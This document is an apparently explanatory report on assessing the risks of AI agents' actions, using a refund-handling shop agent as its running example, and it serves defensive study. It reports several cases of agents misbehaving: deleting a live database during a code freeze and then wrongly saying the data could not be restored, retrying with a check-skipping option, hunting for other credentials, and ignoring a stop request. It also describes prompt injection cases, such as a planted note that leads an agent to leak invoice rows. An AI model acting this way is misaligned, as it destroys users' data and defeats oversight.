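Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

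A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompts were uninformative, such as a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

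Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people coming to trust the agent and changing from approving each step to watching and intervening. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue.

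Both explanations may be partly true. Watching and interrupting works reasonably well for code, because developers can often restore an earlier version. It would do little for the shop's refunds, which staff can't reverse on their own.

In the same study, Anthropic estimates that 73% of the tool calls it sampled from other companies' systems had a human involved in some way. Some of those people may not have really reviewed the action, since the testers who approved dangerous commands were also present. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any review that took place elsewhere in its customers' systems.

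### Automation bias and oversight rules

People deferred to machines long before AI agents existed, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews the evidence. Automation bias causes two kinds of error. People may follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In the shop, an employee might approve a refund for a "broken" lamp although the photo shows it intact, or miss a fraudulent customer because the agent didn't mention anything unusual.

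Experts make these errors too, and Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. In one example, London police judging matches from a live facial recognition system accepted them as correct at three times the system's actual rate of accuracy.

Green examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and found two flaws. First, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably carry out the oversight these policies call for. Second, the promise of oversight makes a poor system seem acceptable and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the agency's leaders to frontline staff. Something similar could happen in the shop if managers released an unreliable agent because "support approves every refund" and then disciplined the employee who approved a wrong refund.

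Green also does not think that more disagreement would solve the problem. Under some guidance, a decision counts as automated if the reviewer hardly ever overrules the machine, which might tempt an organisation to require reviewers to overrule it a certain number of times. But people often overrule algorithms wrongly. In several US jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release. A shop that expected its staff to refuse one refund in ten would probably annoy honest customers without improving its reviews.

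Most of this evidence concerns algorithms that make predictions anyone would find hard, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Checking whether a refund matches an order is easier. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff caught many of the algorithm's errors. People can therefore be useful reviewers in some settings, but an organisation needs evidence that its own reviewers catch errors. Green proposes that an agency should have to provide such evidence, and that it should go through public review and approval, before the agency adopts an algorithm.

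### Fewer and better checkpoints

A common reply is that people might review each prompt properly if they saw fewer prompts, with better information in each. Two experiments from 2026 tested parts of this idea.

Hossain and colleagues studied what a prompt should show. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so someone who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse.

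Eighty volunteers each made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original restriction and a full log. A fourth design gave the same facts as the log but summed up the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and people using it approved 24.2%.

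The gain from adding information looks substantial, but the further gain from the summary is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference between the log and the summary was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design. The volunteers were also probably more alert than an employee who sees one bad refund in a thousand, because they knew their job was to approve or deny requests, and half of the requests were bad.

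Careful review also takes time. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the summary. If the shop had 400 refunds a day, an employee using the summary would spend more than three and a half hours approving them, which is a good reason to want fewer prompts.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether standing rules could reduce overreach. In a simulation, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. Another let a model handle some actions and decided on the rest. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

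The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they gave worse protection. The group that was prompted for every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 40% for the group with rules. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions until later. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% for the group that was prompted for every action.

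Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why people with rules were more permissive. Some of the overreach was mild. For example, every participant with rules who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight allowed the call, and they may have wanted the call made. Still, people who saw fewer prompts did not review them more strictly.

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People clearly engage more with plans, although they may reject one because they prefer a different approach rather than because it is dangerous. The shop could ask an employee to approve the agent's plan for a complicated complaint, as long as the inventory still lists as autonomous any later steps whose details the plan doesn't specify.

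The other part of the reply is to audit approvals, and an employer could copy the method from Anthropic's experiment. The shop could occasionally insert a refund request that an attentive employee should refuse, make sure that approving it moves no money, and record the result. It would need quite a few of these requests, because even if the staff caught all of 20, their true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. None of these studies tested whether such audits make reviewers more careful, but the shop would at least learn whether its review works.

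The shop should record the result in the inventory. If staff miss most of the planted requests, the shop should assess refunds as if nobody reviewed them, even though an employee clicks "approve" each time. It may be better to have that employee review only the refunds that software selects, such as second refunds on one order, and to include the order history and the customer's photo in the approval prompt.

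### Instructions and enforced limits

Telling an agent to ask first does not guarantee that a person reviews its actions, though a team may believe it does. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and did not stop when told to.

A better-known case involved Replit, whose AI agent builds software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live database, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it manually.

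The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". In a post that NDTV quotes, he announced an automatic separation between development and live databases "to prevent this categorically". Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Until then, according to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, users could not discuss ideas with the agent without risking changes to live code.

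According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Before publishing, Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them. Replit now enforces what used to be an instruction, and it asks for approval at one point, when the user has a specific reason to look. These protections apply only to the database Replit manages, so an app that keeps its data elsewhere would need its own check.

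Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about a similar incident. In February 2026, the newspaper reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had let its Kiro coding agent make changes in mid-December. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that, according to the newspaper's sources, the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

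Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected a single service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second incident affecting AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

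Both accounts describe permissions that were too broad, so they lead to much the same conclusion for someone building an inventory. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Kiro's default of asking first did not prevent the outage. Amazon may be right that an engineer could have made the same mistake by hand, but that is also a reason to list what a permission allows, whether a person or an AI system uses it.

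When removing a hazard isn't possible, MIL-STD-882E's order of preference is design changes that reduce the risk, then engineered safety features, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. The Department of Defense advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone when a hazard is critical or catastrophic. An instruction in an agent's prompt resembles a sign, whereas denying the agent access to the live database removes the hazard.

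An enforced limit also has to cover every route to the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way after being denied permission, which is often what the user wants. In its engineering post, Anthropic adapted cases from its internal incident log. In one, a safety check failed before a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. If the shop blocks large refunds in the refund tool but leaves a more powerful payment key where the agent can find it, the agent may use that key to pay the refund.

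### Letting the agent decide when to ask

A capable agent might know which of its actions are dangerous and ask a person only about those. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested whether models use what they know about risk. They ran agents through 144 simulated tasks involving 311 tools, collected 328 distinct cases in which an agent had done something risky, and made three tests from each.

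In the knowledge test, the model received a short description, such as that an agent had deleted files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they were important, and classified the action as risky or not. In the identification test, it made the same judgment from the full record of the case, including the user's request and every tool call. In the execution test, the model took over as the agent just before the risky step and chose the next action. Another model scored the result, and only a completely safe action passed.

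| Test | Pass rate across the models |
|---|---|
| Knowledge: recognises the risk in a short description | Over 98% |
| Identification: recognises it in the full record | 78.2% on average, from 60.3% to 88.4% |
| Execution: acts safely in the same situation | 13.3% on average, from 4.8% to 25.6% |

The gap between what the models know and what they do is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have passed the first two tests. Agents had also already gone wrong in these cases, so the low pass rate in the third test is less surprising and doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

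Tang and colleagues raised the pass rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from 9.1% to 53.6% by adding safety guidelines to the agent's instructions. They then added a step that turns the case into a short description and a verifier, a separate call to the same underlying model that criticises each proposed action before it runs. Together these raised the pass rate to 72.3%. The verifier beat the instructions for all eight models tested, although more than half of the actions by the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B, still failed. The same model therefore often detected a danger when its only task was to look for one, even if it had missed or failed to act on that danger while trying to finish a task.

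This study tested models from 2023 to early 2025. Among them, the gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it did not shrink as general ability rose. Current models are far more capable, but Anthropic's 2026 incidents, in which newer models attacked real systems while treating them as simulated, also suggest that greater ability alone doesn't solve the problem.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Only 11% of the stops in Anthropic's sample were requests for approval or confirmation before an action. Most of the others were for choosing between approaches, gathering test results, clarifying the request or getting missing access.

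The shop can let its agent flag any refund that seems doubtful, but it shouldn't depend on the agent to catch the doubtful ones. If the payments manager wants to review any second refund on an order, the refund tool has to count the refunds and hold the second request, even if the agent doesn't flag it.

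## Assessing the risk of each action

Nobody reviews any of the six actions in the shop's inventory, but they don't need equal attention. A wrong refund costs the shop money, while a ticket closed too early mostly annoys a customer. To decide where to add controls, the shop has to estimate how bad each failure would be and how often it would happen.

### The factors in Singapore's framework

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood, and lists factors that raise either one. It published the list in January 2026 and expanded it that May, in version 1.5, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

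| Factor | What it raises | In the shop | What version 1.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Refunds tolerate fewer errors than meeting summaries | How many business processes depend on the agent, and how critical they are |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Names, addresses and purchases | Memory that keeps such data between sessions |
| Scope of actions | Impact | The agent changes records as well as reading them | Counts the range of actions, where version 1.0 compared numbers of tools |
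| Reversibility | Impact | Nobody can take back an email | Actions that create obligations, such as a sale or contract |
| Access to external systems | Both | The agent can send data out, and strangers can send it instructions | No change |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agent decides when a problem is solved | No change |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Complaints take more steps than order queries | No change |
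| Outside provider | Likelihood | The shop can't see inside a vendor's agent | New factor |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Sub-agents hand work to each other | New factor |

Version 1.5 also advises organisations to weigh the risk against the benefits, and points out that a fixed procedure may suit some jobs better than an agent. Closing the shop's unanswered tickets each night is probably one of these jobs, because a short program can count seven days without a language model.

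IMDA also lists five kinds of harm, which the shop can use to look for hazards in a single row. For refunds, the agent's action would be *erroneous* if it refunded the wrong order, and *unauthorised* if it issued a refund after the return period without asking. The agent would be *biased* if it gave refunds more readily to customers who wrote fluent English. A receipt sent to an old email address could cause a *data breach*, and repeated refund attempts could *disrupt* the payment provider's system.

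The Singapore framework has no formula for combining the factors. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's AI Act, which has categories from minimal to unacceptable risk. Organisations that use the Singapore framework have to set their own risk thresholds.

Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of ticket for its own IT support agent on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then let the agent handle about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, an engineer approves the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

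Dayos considers everything in the automated tier fully reversible and audits only a sample of it. That seems too lenient for password resets. Staff can reset a password again, but they can't undo what an impostor read or copied in the meantime. The shop should ask whether it could reverse the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

### What a wrong refund costs

Suppose the shop's agent issues 700 refunds a week, averaging 40 dollars, and 1% of them are wrong. The expected loss is:

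700 × 0.01 × 40 dollars = 280 dollars a week

The shop can use this figure to decide whether a control is worth its cost. If an employee needs half a minute to check a refund, checking all 700 takes almost six hours and costs about 146 dollars at 25 dollars an hour. An employee who catches half of the wrong refunds saves 140 dollars, so the review would roughly break even.

But the 1% describes ordinary customers. An attacker who finds a message that makes the agent pay will send it again and again, and almost every refund that follows will be wrong. The shop can't estimate the loss from past mistakes, but it can limit it. Suppose the refund tool stops at 6,000 dollars a day and staff need two days to notice an attack:

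6,000 dollars × 2 days = 12,000 dollars

Ordinary refunds total about 4,000 dollars a day, so the cap leaves room for a busy day. The agent can refund at most 100 dollars per order, so an attacker would need at least 120 orders to reach the cap.

The shop needs both figures to see how much it could lose gradually and how much it could lose at once. Routine mistakes have an expected cost of 280 dollars a week, or about 14,600 dollars a year. That is more than the 12,000 dollars an attacker could take, but the attacker could take it in two days. The two losses also need different controls, because reducing one doesn't reduce the other. Halving the error rate saves 140 dollars a week, and noticing the attack within one day halves the amount that could be taken.

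The upper limit depends on its assumptions. Over a long holiday weekend, the two days might become five, which would raise the limit to 30,000 dollars. Someone who stole the shop's payment key could also bypass a cap in the refund tool, so it would be safer for the payment provider to enforce the cap, if it can. Once an attacker has used up the day's allowance, a cap also prevents honest customers from getting refunds until the next day. Neither calculation includes the customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses.

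### Rare failures and clean tests

A failure that happens once in 10,000 actions sounds negligible, but an agent may take 10,000 actions quite soon. If each action fails with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the actions are independent, all *n* of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 10,000, this comes to about 63%. At 700 refunds a week, the shop would reach 10,000 refunds in a little over 14 weeks.

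The same arithmetic applies within a single task. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it makes at least one mistake is about 18%. This is one reason longer tasks are riskier.

Real failures are often not independent. A model update might make the agent misread a new discount code and get every order with that code wrong. Over a year, the shop might see the same number of failures as the formula predicts, but with most of them on one afternoon. The daily cap protects against such a cluster better than a low average error rate does.

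Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence if all *n* tests pass.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Wrong refunds a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
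| 30 | About 10% | 70 |
| 300 | About 1% | 7 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 0.7 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 0.07 |

So the shop could run 300 tests without an error and still have an agent that loses 280 dollars a week. The loss could be larger if the tests don't resemble real requests. Sending the same request 300 times mostly tests that one request, and testing ordinary requests reveals little about what an attacker could do.

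The tester also has to know the right answer. When a customer claims that a lamp arrived broken, the correct decision depends on whether it did. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study of people who build agents, found that the builders lacked reliable ground truth for assessing risks. A shop without it can't be sure that the 300 tests it counted as clean contained no wrong decisions.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

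A team has to identify a possible failure before it can estimate how often that failure will happen. Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for this. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that the team works forward from a single part or function. It asks how that part could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow, and then looks for ways to prevent the failure or limit its effects.

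In the traditional version, the team also scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice. Multiplying the three gives a number for ranking the failures. Here is how the shop might analyse changing a delivery address, with invented scores:

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
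|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent omits the flat number | Long address in a chat message | The courier returns the parcel | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |
| The agent changes the wrong order | The customer has two open orders | A parcel goes to the wrong house | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| The change fails, but the agent reports success | The database responds too slowly | The parcel goes to the old address | 4 | 3 | 7 | 84 |
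| The agent obeys an impostor | Somebody stole the customer's password | A thief receives the parcel | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 |

The table shows how a control would change the risk score. If the tool reads the address back from the database before the agent replies, a failed change becomes easy to notice. The team might then lower that detection score from 7 to 2, which reduces the product from 84 to 24.

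*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI and adds a column for observable signals of each failure. It also covers organisational causes of failure, such as weak control of changes or unclear escalation paths. In the shop, for example, a warehouse worker might notice a strange address and not know whom to tell.

Detection scores are easy to get wrong because a team may assume its monitoring works. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA to sort the alerts from an agent system that performed an audit procedure. They ran the system 220 times on synthetic documents, some with planted errors. Their rules used severity levels from MIL-STD-882E and sent 243 of roughly 10,450 findings to people, leaving the rest to automated tracking.

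Despite the apparent large time saving, the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. A team that relied on these monitors to catch individual errors should have given detection the worst possible score. As with refund approvals, the shop can check its own scores by planting a few errors.

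A language model can help fill in such a table, though mainly the written descriptions. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) found that models speed up the work and suggest new failures, but estimate the three scores inconsistently.

### System-theoretic process analysis

FMEA starts from a failure, but people can also be harmed when every part works as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which researchers at MIT developed, is a method for finding these cases by treating safety as a problem of control. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes its four steps. First, the team defines the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. Next, it lists the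 unsafe control actions, and finally it works out how each could happen.

For closing a ticket, the agent is the controller and the ticket's history is its feedback. The loss is that a customer with a real problem gets no help. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when it should | Solved tickets stay open, and staff overlook an urgent one among them | Alert staff when too many tickets are open |
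| The controller acts when it shouldn't | The agent closes a ticket while the customer is waiting for the shop | Close a ticket only if the shop asked the last question |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent closes the ticket before the payment provider confirms the refund, and nobody sees the refund fail | Wait for the confirmation |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The nightly job keeps closing tickets after staff have found a fault | Let staff halt the job at once |

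FMEA can miss cases like that of the waiting customer. Suppose a customer asks when a replacement will arrive, and an employee promises to find out but forgets. After seven days without a reply from the customer, the nightly job closes the ticket, as the shop specified. The schedule, the tool and the agent all worked, so an analysis of the closing tool alone might find nothing wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the same reason for using STPA on AI systems, which is that a loss can occur even if every component in the control loop operates properly.

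The method takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework*, a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At that rate, the shop's six rows would produce 24 unsafe control actions and 96 loss scenarios. It would make sense to start with the actions that staff can't undo.

Researchers have recently applied STPA to several kinds of AI system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used it on a system in which language models call other programs. Its checklist is more detailed, separating wrong timing from wrong order and stopping early from continuing too long. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examined AI-assisted safety tools. The hazards it lists include emailing a report before anyone has resolved its validation errors, which is another action in the wrong order.

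*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) looked at the larger danger of people losing control over AI. It includes the constraint that safeguards must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they don't, the system must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The shop therefore needs a new assessment when it switches to a more capable model, even if the tools stay the same.

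### How two harmless actions combine into a leak

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant of these studies for an action inventory. Its example is a calendar agent with tools to list events, update an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting with a colleague. With the user's consent, the agent moves the meeting. It then emails the colleague to explain why, and mentions the appointment.

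Reading the calendar and sending an email are both ordinary parts of the agent's job, and no attacker is involved. The leak occurs only when the agent puts information from the calendar into the email.

The shop's agent could cause a similar leak without exceeding any limit in the inventory. It reads only the signed-in customer's orders and emails only the address on the account. But suppose a couple share an account and a mailbox, and one of them asks the agent about returning shoes. The agent emails the instructions along with a list of recent purchases, including a pregnancy test. If the shop assessed the inventory rows for reading orders and sending email separately, it might rate both as low risks.

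A team can go through the 15 pairs that six rows make in an afternoon. The 24 tools in Claude's Gmail connector make 276 pairs, and some leaks need three actions, so following the data is more practical. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. A team can trace private data the same way, by marking each action that brings it in and each action that could carry it out. In the shop, private data comes in when the agent reads an order and can leave through an email.

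Doshi and colleagues use STPA to turn such hazards into rules on the flow of data and the order of tool calls. Software outside the agent would block some flows, require others, allow safe ones, and ask the user about the rest. For example, it could keep private details from reaching the email tool but require an email to every attendee when a meeting is rescheduled. The shop could similarly let the agent send fixed templates freely and hold any email that lists purchases.

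The researchers tested their rules on a model of the calendar agent written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Without the rules, the analysis quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found no leaks in the sequences it explored, which were limited to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is strong evidence about the model, but a real agent would also need correct labels on its data, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules.

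Giving each action to a separate agent doesn't necessarily prevent actions from being combined either. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a support agent only handles tickets and looks up accounts. An attacker compromises a scheduling component connected to it, and from there reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation hasn't separated the agents properly.

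### Deriving risks from capabilities

A team that starts every assessment from scratch will overlook risks, and a large organisation may have hundreds of agents to assess. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a shared register of risks that teams at GovTech (the Singapore government's technology agency) and elsewhere can use as a starting point.

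Each risk in the register has three parts. The first is the element of the system where the risk originates, which can be a component such as the model, a design choice such as access controls, or a capability such as running code. The second is the failure mode, in which the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. The third is at least one resulting hazard, such as a data breach or a service disruption. For example, one entry is that an agent may overwhelm a database with repeated queries. The element is the capability to manage files and data, the failure mode is agent failure, and the hazard is disruption to applications and infrastructure.

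Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things. Under their scheme, the shop's refunds belong to "business transactions". Going through the failure modes gives three risks: the agent might refund the wrong order, a customer might trick it into paying, or the payment tool might pay twice after a timeout. The shop still needs its own inventory to know how much money is at stake.

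Teams then score the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5, and add controls for those that reach the organisation's threshold on both. In one worked example, 38 risks from the register apply to an agent that researches topics on the web. The company's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection from a malicious website scores 4 and 5, so it meets both. Ten risks remain, with 17 controls. For an agent that builds web apps, 48 risks apply and 25 remain, partly because that company sets a lower threshold for likelihood.

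Requiring both scores to be high can exclude catastrophic but rare risks. Either company's thresholds would drop a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2. They might exclude the shop's 12,000-dollar attack while keeping minor, frequent errors on the list. A safer rule would keep every risk with a very high impact, however unlikely it seems.

Khoo and colleagues suggest including only risks that research or real cases support, which keeps the register manageable but may delay adding new dangers. The list also changes over time. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* now has 46 risks and 88 controls, making it shorter than the 2025 paper's list for the app-building agent alone.

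### Scoring actions with AURA

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose scoring individual actions, either before release or while the agent runs. They break an action's risk into dimensions, such as privacy, consent and reversibility, and consider each in the contexts where it applies, such as an untrusted website. A language model or a person gives every combination a score between 0 and 1. The total is:

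γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d)

Here *s* is the score for dimension *d* in context *c*, *p* is the weight of that context within the dimension, and *u* is the weight of the dimension. Dividing γ by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a result from 0 to 100. Under the sample thresholds, the agent may go ahead if the result is below 30, needs some safeguard between 30 and 60, and must ask a person above 60. In one example, an agent filling in a sign-up form on an untrusted site gets a result of 58, so it checks the email address and the user's identity before submitting.

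The formula is a weighted average, so several low risk scores can offset a very high one. Suppose the shop rates an email on five equally important dimensions. Privacy gets 1.0, because the email could reveal everything, and the other four get 0.1 each. The result is 28, so the agent sends the email without asking anyone.

Satta Chiris and Mishra address this problem with a second measure, which shows how unevenly the risk is distributed. In this example, that measure would be 72 out of 100. They recommend a targeted review when the total is low but the risk is unevenly distributed, but their sample thresholds use only the total. An organisation that adopts AURA should add a rule to stop the action if any single score is very high.

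The numbers also look more precise than they are. Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate the method with an example but don't compare its scores with actual losses, so nobody knows whether an action that scores 58 causes more harm than one that scores 40. If a language model does the scoring, it may make the same mistakes as the agent. *The Perils of Agency* found the same problem in many of the controls developers use, including models that judge other models. AURA can let the agent act alone after a user has repeatedly approved similar low-risk actions, but the user may have approved them only out of habit.

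### Risk matrices and multiplied scores

Most organisations will probably use a simpler method, the risk matrix, which is a table that gives each combination of likelihood and severity a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that these tables can rank risks in the wrong order.

A shop might call a failure severe if it costs more than 100 dollars and frequent if it happens more than ten times a week. It would then rate the risk low if the failure is neither severe nor frequent, medium if it is one of the two, and high if it is both.

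| Failure | Times a week | Cost each time | Rating | Expected loss a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 7 | 40 dollars | Low | 280 dollars |
| Ticket closed too early | 20 | 2 dollars | Medium | 40 dollars |

The matrix rates early closures above wrong refunds, although they cost one seventh as much. Wrong refunds fall just below both boundaries, while early closures are far above one and far below the other. Cox found that such errors are worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would do better. The shop's risks follow this pattern, since customers mistype addresses every day but thieves seldom take over accounts.

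Multiplying scores can cause a similar reversal. Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not how far apart the levels are, so a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. A loss of 100,000 dollars once in 100 years gets a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1, for a product of 5. A loss of 100 dollars once a year gets a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 3, for a product of 6. But the expected loss is 1,000 dollars a year in the first case and 100 in the second. The products in the FMEA table have the same weakness, so an 84 there isn't necessarily a greater risk than an 80.

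People also interpret the categories differently. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, compares two definitions of "improbable". One is "virtually improbable and unrealistic", and the other is that an incident would need a rare combination of factors. An agent that handles thousands of requests will encounter quite a few such combinations.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on Canadian data about infections from blood transfusions, where the more severe infections were indeed rarer. The matrix ranked the real infections correctly, although the largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest. A reversal appeared only after they added four invented data points that fitted the pattern. The matrix rated two of these,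 with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, as medium, but rated a real virus with a calculated risk of 10 as low.

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. A matrix is quick to use and gets people from different departments to discuss the same risks. The shop could use one to decide which rows to analyse first, and then record the estimated frequency and cost beside each rating. The estimates would also let it add risks together. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that ratings cannot be added up, so 40 low risks never become a medium one, however much they cost in total.

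The person who chooses the rating may have an interest in the result. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) warns that matrices can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, are biased or have an agenda. A product team that wants to release its agent on Friday has a reason to choose "medium" if "high" would require a more senior signature. The shop could ask the team and someone outside it to each estimate the frequency and cost before seeing the other's figures.

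## Actions that cannot be listed in advance

The shop's inventory has six rows because the agent's tools are narrow. Suppose the shop also gives the agent a web browser to chase lost parcels on the couriers' websites. The browser adds one row, but the agent could use it to track a parcel, file a claim, accept a poor settlement, order shipping labels at the shop's expense or change the password of the shop's courier account. Going through the tool's inputs one at a time no longer works, because the inputs are every possible click and text entry on every page the agent can open.

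An agent's actions are even harder to list in advance if it has a command line or can write code, because it can then build tools that nobody gave it. A complete list of such an agent's actions seems impossible, and this is the most serious objection to the method.

Even when an AI system has only narrow tools, its possible effects are hard to list in full, because some depend on the sequence of actions. Six actions can form about 60 million different sequences of ten steps. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to restart a service. An attacker plants text in a log that leads the agent to restart the service repeatedly. Each restart passes the check when considered individually, but together the restarts keep the service down.

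The set of actions an agent can take can also grow after the team has finished listing them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may acquire new tools or channels while it runs, for example by following a link from an outsider. In a demonstration the paper cites, security researchers at Zenity Labs used prompt injection to open a new chat channel to an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents that act on the web. An attacker could then send the agent messages through that channel.

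### Why risk assessors refuse

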